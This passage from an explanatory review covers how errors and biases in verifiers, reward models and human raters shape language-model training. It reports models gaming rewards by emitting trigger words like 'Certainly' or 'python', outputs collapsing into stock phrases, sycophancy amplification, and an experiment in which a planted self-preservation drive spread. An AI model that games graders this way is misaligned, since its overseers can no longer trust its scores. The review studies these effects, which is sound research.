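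"Rate, not fate" is also still a prediction, because the runs stopped long before any of the models converged. It no longer holds even in theory if the developer adds the usual penalty for diverging from a reference model. Training then converges where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* makes the final policy worse. Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that the effect of wrong rewards also depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems when rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, against 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although *J* was still positive at 0.4.

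### Errors that depend on the response

A biased reviewer's errors depend on features of the response. Egashira and colleagues compared such errors with random ones, using the decimal sums described earlier. They chose sums that Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B got right about 20% of the time before training. Each of the 500 training updates used four responses to each of 64 new sums. After training, each model tried 500 fresh sums 16 times each, with the following average scores.

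| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in the usual format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

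When the errors were random, neither kind was clearly worse. Wrong acceptances hurt Qwen slightly more, while wrong rejections hurt OLMo much more. When the errors were tied to a feature, wrong acceptances did far more damage. Rejecting the usual format lowered scores by less than one point by the end, while accepting one trigger word destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic.

The model's own learning changes the checker's error rates. Once the model has dropped the format that the checker wrongly rejects, the checker is accurate. When the checker instead accepts any response with a trigger word, learning gives it more chances to be wrong. At the start, ordinary responses earned an average reward of about 0.2, because about a fifth of them were right, while responses with the trigger word always earned 1. The models therefore learned to produce the trigger word, and the checker could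 wrongly accept any response that contained it. When all responses contain the trigger word, all of them pass, every group is empty and learning stops.

The level at which the models' arithmetic stops improving depends on what they learn along with the word. Models that learned to say "Certainly" put it at the start and then worked through the sum properly, so their arithmetic improved a good deal before the rewards stopped carrying information. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. Models that learned to say "python" began writing something that looked like a computer program, followed by an output they had made up. The correct answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is 79.637, but one such response gave −33.054.

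*J* could not have predicted this. Rad and colleagues' equation allows a collapse only when *J* is negative, and the "python" checker's *J* could not be negative because the checker never rejected a right answer. The equation covers only random errors. *J* was also a poor guide for a checker that rejects English, where it was close to zero at the start but the models still learned.

Of these checkers, that one most resembles a reviewer opposed to a model's default tendency, because the models at first wrote almost entirely in English. The delay was longer than with the rejected format, since the models had to escape the language rule before they could get much reward for better arithmetic. Their accuracy then rose along a similar curve. Strong opposition to a default therefore did surprisingly little lasting harm, but it was no better than fair marking. The models could also avoid rejection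 by changing the form of their answers. If a checker rejects every answer in some field whatever its form, the model gets no reward there and stalls, much like Turner's agent who gives up.

In one further experiment, an opposed checker accidentally helped Qwen. Egashira and colleagues combined the two rules, so that the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly" unless it was in English. Qwen switched to Chinese as before, stopped producing the English word and so never found the loophole. Its progress was delayed but did not plateau. OLMo collapsed completely under the same rule. A bias against a model's default behaviour can therefore keep the model from finding a loophole that the default would have led to, but the same bias can be disastrous for a model that finds another way around it.

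These results come from one task. On that task, they held up over three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and, broadly, with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### When a loophole does damage

To find out why one trigger stops progress and another destroys it, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. Take all the responses that contain the trigger, work out the advantage *A*\* that an accurate checker would have given each of them, and average:

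$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of responses with the trigger. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, for example, a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If both right answers and one wrong answer contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is one third. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany good work.

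They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the results show the pattern. The product column multiplies the two columns before it.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
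| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Phrases correlated with good work become more common as good work does, and the model plateaus. A rare phrase correlated with bad work tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it, but a common one comes to dominate the output. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering.

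Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product does separate the harmless phrase from the disastrous one, which both have a negative conditional advantage. But it doesn't rank all four phrases correctly, because the one with a slightly negative product did less harm than either of those with a positive product, so it is safer to look at conditional advantage and initial frequency separately.

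How often a model writes the trigger also explains why the same trigger can be harmless in one model and harmful in another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote the word, so it never earned an undeserved reward and learned as if the checker were accurate. A less reliable loophole also did less harm. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word at all.

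The direction of an error can matter more than its size. One of the lenient checkers accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. Egashira and colleagues halved this tolerance by accepting errors on only one side. This stricter checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100. If a checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that aims at 100 has equal room for error on both sides. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest aim is 105. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker similarly pushed the model towards systematic over- or underestimation. This evidence suggests that an imprecise but unbiased reviewer can be better than a stricter, biased one.

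They also tried switching to an accurate checker for some updates. With one accurate update in ten, learning was delayed rather than stalled. Preventing the "python" collapse required the accurate checker on every second update. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct sums. The flawed checker then passed every answer, so only the accurate checker provided a training signal.

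### The errors of real checkers

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, but checkers in everyday use also make many. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, and between 42% and 65% on general science questions. In one audit of about 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation, so the checking was biased against some ways of writing an answer as well as too strict.

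The damage from such rejections seems modest. In one experiment in the survey, a small language model rechecked every answer the checker rejected. This raised the trained model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5% and made each update take about 6% longer.

Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting bad work, and some of these errors are easy to find. Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase about 81% of the time on average. In a training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". This loophole resembles the "Certainly" one, but nobody planted it, and the result was much worse because the outputs contained no answer.

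Software tests also accept some incorrect programs, because they try each program on only a few inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. The study used a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, plus about a hundred extra tests per task that another project had generated. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests in one set of runs and only the extra tests in another, with everything else the same.

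The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were actually wrong.

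A reviewer that accepts bad work doesn't always do harm. The rate of undeserved rewards was as high in the first few updates as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The model seems to have been rewarded for mistakes it would have made anyway, without learning to make more of them. This is probably because each weak set of tests accepted a different wrong program, so no single habit worked on many tasks as "Certainly" did. Zhang found similar results in two other model families, but all three models were very small and the tasks were short. A more capable model might find a trick that these missed.

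Wrong answer keys lie somewhere in between. When experimenters in Gupta and Joshi's survey replaced correct answers with a model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy in mathematics fell by 1.5 points with a tenth of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. There was no trigger word to exploit, but such a key consistently rewards the model's typical mistakes, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

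### Training on trusted rejections alone

If a checker's rejections are reliable and its acceptances are not, a developer can ignore the acceptances. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They first used responses from Qwen3-4B to measure how reliable several checkers' verdicts were.

| Task and checker | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
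|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (CodeContests), public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Programming (TACO), public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| Logic puzzles, checks of format and rules | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Olympiad mathematics, the model's own search for errors | 96% | 46% | 13% |

The method makes rejected responses less likely but does not make accepted ones more likely, because a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. The penalty on a response weakens once the model is less likely to write it than before training, which keeps the model from replacing old failures with new ones.

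A rejection shows what the model should avoid but not what it should do instead. Xu and colleagues deal with this by weighting each rejected response by the share of responses in its group that the checker accepted. If the checker accepts four of 16 responses, the other 12 count at a quarter of full strength. If it accepts none, the group has no effect on training, so the model learns nothing from a reviewer that rejects everything, even though the method trains only on rejected responses.

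Across the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after ordinary group relative policy optimization and 52.9% after training on rejections alone. How the three results compare depends on the number of attempts allowed. These are the results for the CodeContests programming problems.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 | Solved in 512 |
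|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary, with both verdicts | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Rejections alone | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training was far better at producing one good answer, even though it included flawed acceptances. It concentrated the model on the solutions it already tended to produce. Training on rejections alone barely improved the first attempt but left the model with a much wider range of solutions, including some to problems that the untrained model couldn't solve in 512 attempts. The wider range also carried over to programming problems from other collections, where ordinary training brought no average gain.

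These experiments give some support to the idea that fault-finding can improve a model, but their reviewers were lenient, not hostile. Xu and colleagues kept only the reviewers' rejections, which leniency doesn't distort. The rejections of a reviewer biased against a model's habits are less trustworthy, so the same method would train the model to avoid good work in the style the reviewer dislikes.

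### Better scores from random rewards

A reviewer that assigns rewards by coin toss is the limiting case of a bad reviewer. It accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all right ones, so *J* is zero. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points when trained with such rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind *DeepSeekMath*, got a very different result in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it for 300 updates and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

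| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers should have made the model much worse, judging by *J*. However, the gains didn't carry over well to other models or to newer problems. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with the coin toss and the other uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rewards that didn't depend on right answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended.

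*Spurious Rewards* traces the improvement to the model's tendency to reason by writing Python code, though it had no means of running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

More frequent use of code can't fully explain the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised the overall score to about 58%, and using it in every answer would have raised it to only 60.9%. Training with coin-toss rewards raised it to 70.8%. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or the training strengthened other useful habits.

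How a coin toss can strengthen a habit is also unclear, since on average it gives every response an advantage of zero. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, the algorithm's limit on each update, favours whatever the model already tends to do. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they repeated the experiment, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that its influence on the updates was at least 17 times smaller than that of the random rewards. Removing the limit often improved scores. They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A version of Llama trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 updates without the limit, before its training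 broke down. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model gained much less than the 7B one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. In a group of *G* responses with *n* right answers, they put the average damage at

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

which for a group of 16 is 4 with eight right answers and 1.75 with 14. But this is exactly the signal that an accurate reviewer would have supplied, so random rewards destroy all of it in both cases. The strong model merely had less to lose. That may explain why its scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they rise.

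Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used freshly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This fits the weak results on AIME 2025 well.

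Memory can't fully explain the gains either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from shortly after it had moved on to selected, more task-focused material. Both versions then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The reviewer and the work under review were the same for both, so the difference must come from what the models had already learned.

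Some of Mao and colleagues' gains look larger, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%, but that run was the best of 16, and the average gain was 4.5 points. Random updates send different runs in different directions, and identifying the best one requires the correct answers, which were not used to compute the rewards.

The starting scores may also be misleading. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their gains from baselines that were too low, and that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that the untrained model was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raised its score considerably.

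None of these explanations covers all the results, and several could be true at once. Memorised problems probably account for a good part of the gain on MATH-500, and existing habits that training strengthened probably account for most of the gain on new problems. In either case, the improvement came from what the model had already learned, not from the reviewer. If a model improves under a grader that penalises its habits, the experimenter therefore needs to repeat the run with random rewards, on problems newer than the model and with more than one model family, before concluding that the grader's hostility contributed.

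## What training does with the preferences of raters and reward models

Egashira and colleagues wrote their checker's bias into its code, where anyone could read it. A human rater's bias reaches the model less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The raters record which response they preferred but not why, so the data doesn't show whether they chose it for its bullet points or its correctness.

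### How a preference becomes a bonus

Reward models typically rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers response *y* to response *y*′:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In a perfect fit, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that raters choose the first option over the second.

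Suppose raters judge quality *q* fairly but also like some feature, such as bold text. Between two equally good responses, they choose the one with the feature with probability *p*, and the feature shifts their log-odds by the same amount in every other comparison. Let φ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without. The reward that fits their choices is then

$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,\varphi(y), \qquad b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

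plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The feature earns a bonus of *b* in good and bad responses alike. If the raters dislike the feature, *b* is negative.

The policy then trains on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from the reference model. In theory, training ends at

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the feature is unrelated to quality, this multiplies the odds that it appears by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives the same multiplier for the odds of one response over another. The table shows the multiplier's effect for invented preferences and β = 0.1.

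| Raters choose the feature, quality being equal | Bonus | Responses with it before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% of the time | +0.12 | 20% | 45% |
| 60% of the time | +0.41 | 20% | 94% |
| 40% of the time | −0.41 | 90% | 14% |

A tilt of three percentage points among the raters, which would be hard to notice, more than doubles the frequency of the feature. In the last row, the raters mildly dislike something the model does by default, and training nearly eliminates it. But the bonus does not change *q*, so within either style, a better response earns the same additional reward as it would from fair raters. A constant dislike therefore adds no incentive to improve. Turner's reviewer could raise effort because it made approval depend on precision, a condition this formula lacks.

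Features of a response often correlate with its quality, positively or negatively. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this case for the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The habit spreads if the average of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. When β is small, the few highest rewards dominate, which can reverse the result. Suppose every response in a model's usual style scores 5, while in another style nine responses in ten score 4 and the tenth scores 8. The usual style has the higher average, 5 against 4.4, and with β = 10 it becomes more common. With β = 1 it becomes less common, because the occasional 8 outweighs all the other scores.

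### How little biased data it takes

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured such bonuses with pairs of responses that differed only in format. With ties counted as half, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 2.1, and the version with emojis 87% of the time. Reward models varied more. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%, so a reward model can be biased against a formatting habit as well as for one. Users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, also tended to choose longer responses with more lists, though some of those responses may have been better.

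Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, added a few in which the formatted version always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Biased comparisons added | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
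| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Fewer than one comparison in a hundred was enough to produce a strong bias. However, the design made this easy because the rest of the data contained no bold text or lists, so the added comparisons were the reward model's only evidence about them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) mixed biased comparisons into ordinary data without removing anything. When they used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, the bias grew noticeably with a 5% share of biased comparisons but not with a 3% share. The threshold probably depends on how much evidence the other data contain about the same feature.

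Optimization then increased the biases. Llama-3-8B-it already used a lot of bold text and lists, and used more after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons instead of on a reward model's scores. This happened even when the reward model that labelled the comparisons was trained without any formatted examples. Methods that keep collecting and scoring new responses during training produced more formatting than a single round of DPO with the same number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

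Deleting all formatted examples was a poor remedy because it removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model worse at judging everything else. Training the reward model to give separate scores for quality and format worked much better. It reduced how often the model chose bold text from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

### What automated searches find

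Zhang and colleagues knew which formats to test, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to look for biases nobody had named. One model reads responses with their rewards and suggests features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the response without it. The most promising candidates go through further rounds of variation.

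They searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time led a standard ranking of reward models. Of the 17 candidate preferences that reached the final test on new prompts, 10 held up. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search arrived at it through spelling mistakes and doubled words, both of which lowered the reward. A follow-up test about made-up events gave a more worrying result. Adding specific false details raised the reward by an average of 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

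Some preferences depended on the topic. Over a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model gave higher scores to bold text but not to lists, while for how-to guides it gave higher scores to both. Treating the bias as a single bonus for each feature is therefore a simplification. The search also looks only for features that the reward model scores highly and the judge rates poorly, so it would be less likely to find a bias against a harmless feature of the policy's responses.

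### A penalty on verbosity

Many corrections for reward bias target length. The simplest is to subtract points for every token, which deliberately biases the reviewer against long responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the same Skywork reward model and group relative policy optimization. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting for 600 steps. At the 8-point setting, a 25-token sentence of caveats incurs a 2-point deduction, however useful the caveats are.

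| Measure | No penalty | Harshest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Training with the penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the models also became more confident and much less accurate when they had to produce an answer themselves. Their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

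Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where correcting one bias redirects optimization onto another that is correlated with it. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedging takes words, so a policy trained to be brief can drop its hedges and be rewarded for both brevity and confidence. Similarly, the salesman whose biased manager cared too much about service neglected sales. However, the rise in stated confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to work out an answer.

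A standard test of the corrected reward model could have missed all this, because it uses a fixed collection of responses and the policy writes different ones after training. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They keep the collection, the reward model and the correction the same, and vary only the starting policy. With one starting policy the correction succeeds, with another it improves the work but shifts a second bias, and with the other two it makes the work worse, either by substitution or by overcorrection. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer has to examine what the trained policy writes and measure the other biases too, though a bias that nobody measures can still grow unnoticed.

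One published correction for length seemed to work almost perfectly, reducing the average correlation between reward and length across a whole collection of responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But a re-examination compared responses to the same prompt and found that, after the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones. In three of those models, the new bias was larger than the old one. None of 30 published works on correcting reward biases reported enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another.

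Length may also be tied to sycophancy. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length might therefore favour taking the user's side, but sycophancy did not change reliably in the training runs.

### Removing the bias instead of opposing it

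A fixed charge per token takes no account of how strongly the reward model favours length in the first place. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, estimate the reward model's own dependence on a feature and subtract that. The last step of many reward models is a weighted sum of internal measurements, with weights *w*. BiasReducer finds the direction *C* in which those measurements vary with, say, length, and changes the weights to

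$$w' = w - s\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With *s* = 1, moving along *C* no longer changes the reward. For each feature, the method chooses the *s* that changes the rewards most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on ordinary comparisons. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections that seem to matter most there, which may include corrections for confidence and hedging as well as length.

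Liu and colleagues trained two policies, one with a 7-billion-parameter reward model before the edit and one with the same model after it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' responses from 1 to 10, and also rated their unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
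| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made Qwen's responses 57 words longer and barely better. The edited reward improved them more and added only 11 words. For Llama, the edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy but didn't change quality. These results are better than those from the length penalty on the same Llama model, although the reward models and tests were different. They don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse in Lamparth and colleagues' runs, so they don't rule out a similar substitution.

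In these runs, models trained with a less biased reviewer matched or exceeded the quality of those trained with a biased one. Lamparth and colleagues' runs show the danger of trying to make a reviewer fairer by adding an opposite bias of arbitrary size.

### When the slanted responses are the better ones

Raters can strengthen a slant that they don't share and may even dislike. In RLHF, the model in training often writes both responses in a comparison. If its slanted responses are also its better ones, raters who care about quality will keep choosing them. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. Despite the name, it can happen without the model knowing that it is in training.

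In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that included the word "AI" or a bad response that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair. Only the higher-ranked response contained "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. After training on GPT-4.1's rankings, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

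When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings chose the one *with* "AI" 77% of the time, because the word tended to appear in better responses and the reward model learned to reward the word itself. The rankings therefore reinforced the policy model's habit of using the word, despite GPT-4.1's mild bias against it.

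The word also spread without a reward model biased toward it. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models that penalized the word to pick the highest-scoring of up to 16 responses. The word still became more common as the number of responses grew, because responses containing it scored higher on average despite the penalty. This is the condition described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The word did not spread when responses with and without it were about equally good, but when those with it were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised its frequency from 11% to 33%.

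The biased data could also affect models without this correlation. With a reward model trained on the skewed comparisons, the word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one ordinary model and from 11% to 15% in another. Best-of-16 selection amplified the keyword and all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues built in, including promotion of Nike, claims that one sex is superior, and a drive for self-preservation.

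Methods that reduced the slant also limited the gains in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the policies trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the word spread to every response, and the policy won more than 90% of the time. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the word in the fifth round, but also slowed the improvement in quality.

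Hahm and colleagues leave open whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training, since they built the correlation themselves. Such correlations do occur naturally. In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right much more often when it wrote Python code. A rater with a mild dislike of code would probably still have rewarded it, but one with a strong dislike would have trained the model away from its better method. A reviewer who opposes a default therefore needs to know how good it is compared with what the model would do instead.

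### Raters who lean the other way

Political opinion would be a good topic for testing the effects of hostile raters, because researchers have documented a left-leaning tendency in ChatGPT and the raters' slant would be easy to establish. No training study has turned up in which human raters with a known slant judged a model that leaned the other way.

The closest study is *PoliTune* (2024), which used DPO on preference data favouring right-leaning answers. This shifted Llama3-8B to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) produced similar shifts in chosen directions by training on example answers, without raters. Both confirm that slanted training data can shift a model's political slant. Neither tests whether a model argues more carefully when it has to satisfy people who disagree with it.

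Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant dislike of left-leaning answers would only change how often the model gives them. But raters may also check claims they dislike more closely than claims they like. If so, the difference in reward between a well-supported and a badly supported answer would be larger on the side they oppose, and training would push the model more strongly to support those answers well. This is conjecture, and it would be wrong if the raters rejected every left-leaning answer, however well supported. A test should therefore measure the difference in reward separately for each side.

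### Raters whose standards shift

The formulas so far treat a rater's bias as fixed, but a human reviewer's bias changes with what they have been told, how long they have been working and perhaps how they feel.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

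After hours of checking, participants got about 74% of the questions right, no better than the 75% they would have got by accepting every GPT-4 answer. A list of research questions written by GPT-4 didn't help either, and experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the truth when GPT-4 had been wrong. If people like these supplied the training labels, training would reward a model for errors that a layperson can't easily refute. Recchia and colleagues had no group that expected the model to be mostly wrong, so their experiment doesn't show whether sceptics would have done better.

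Reviewers who start out sceptical may become less so over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 31% of AI submissions and 38% of human ones. By June, their approval rate was 10 percentage points higher for AI submissions than for human ones.

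Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if scrutiny stayed constant. Yu and colleagues also did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Projects used these reviews to decide which code to accept, not to train the agents. But if raters in training behave the same way, a developer who relies on their severity will have to keep measuring it, for example by slipping in responses of known quality.

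Much labelling work involves disturbing material, low pay and high quotas. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under emotional strain might favour responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from such raters, who choose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often than usual. The overall preference for it then rises by three points, from 50% to 53%. In the example above, a preference of that size took a feature from 20% of responses to 45%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

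Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to detect. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has yet shown that strain changes RLHF raters' preferences.

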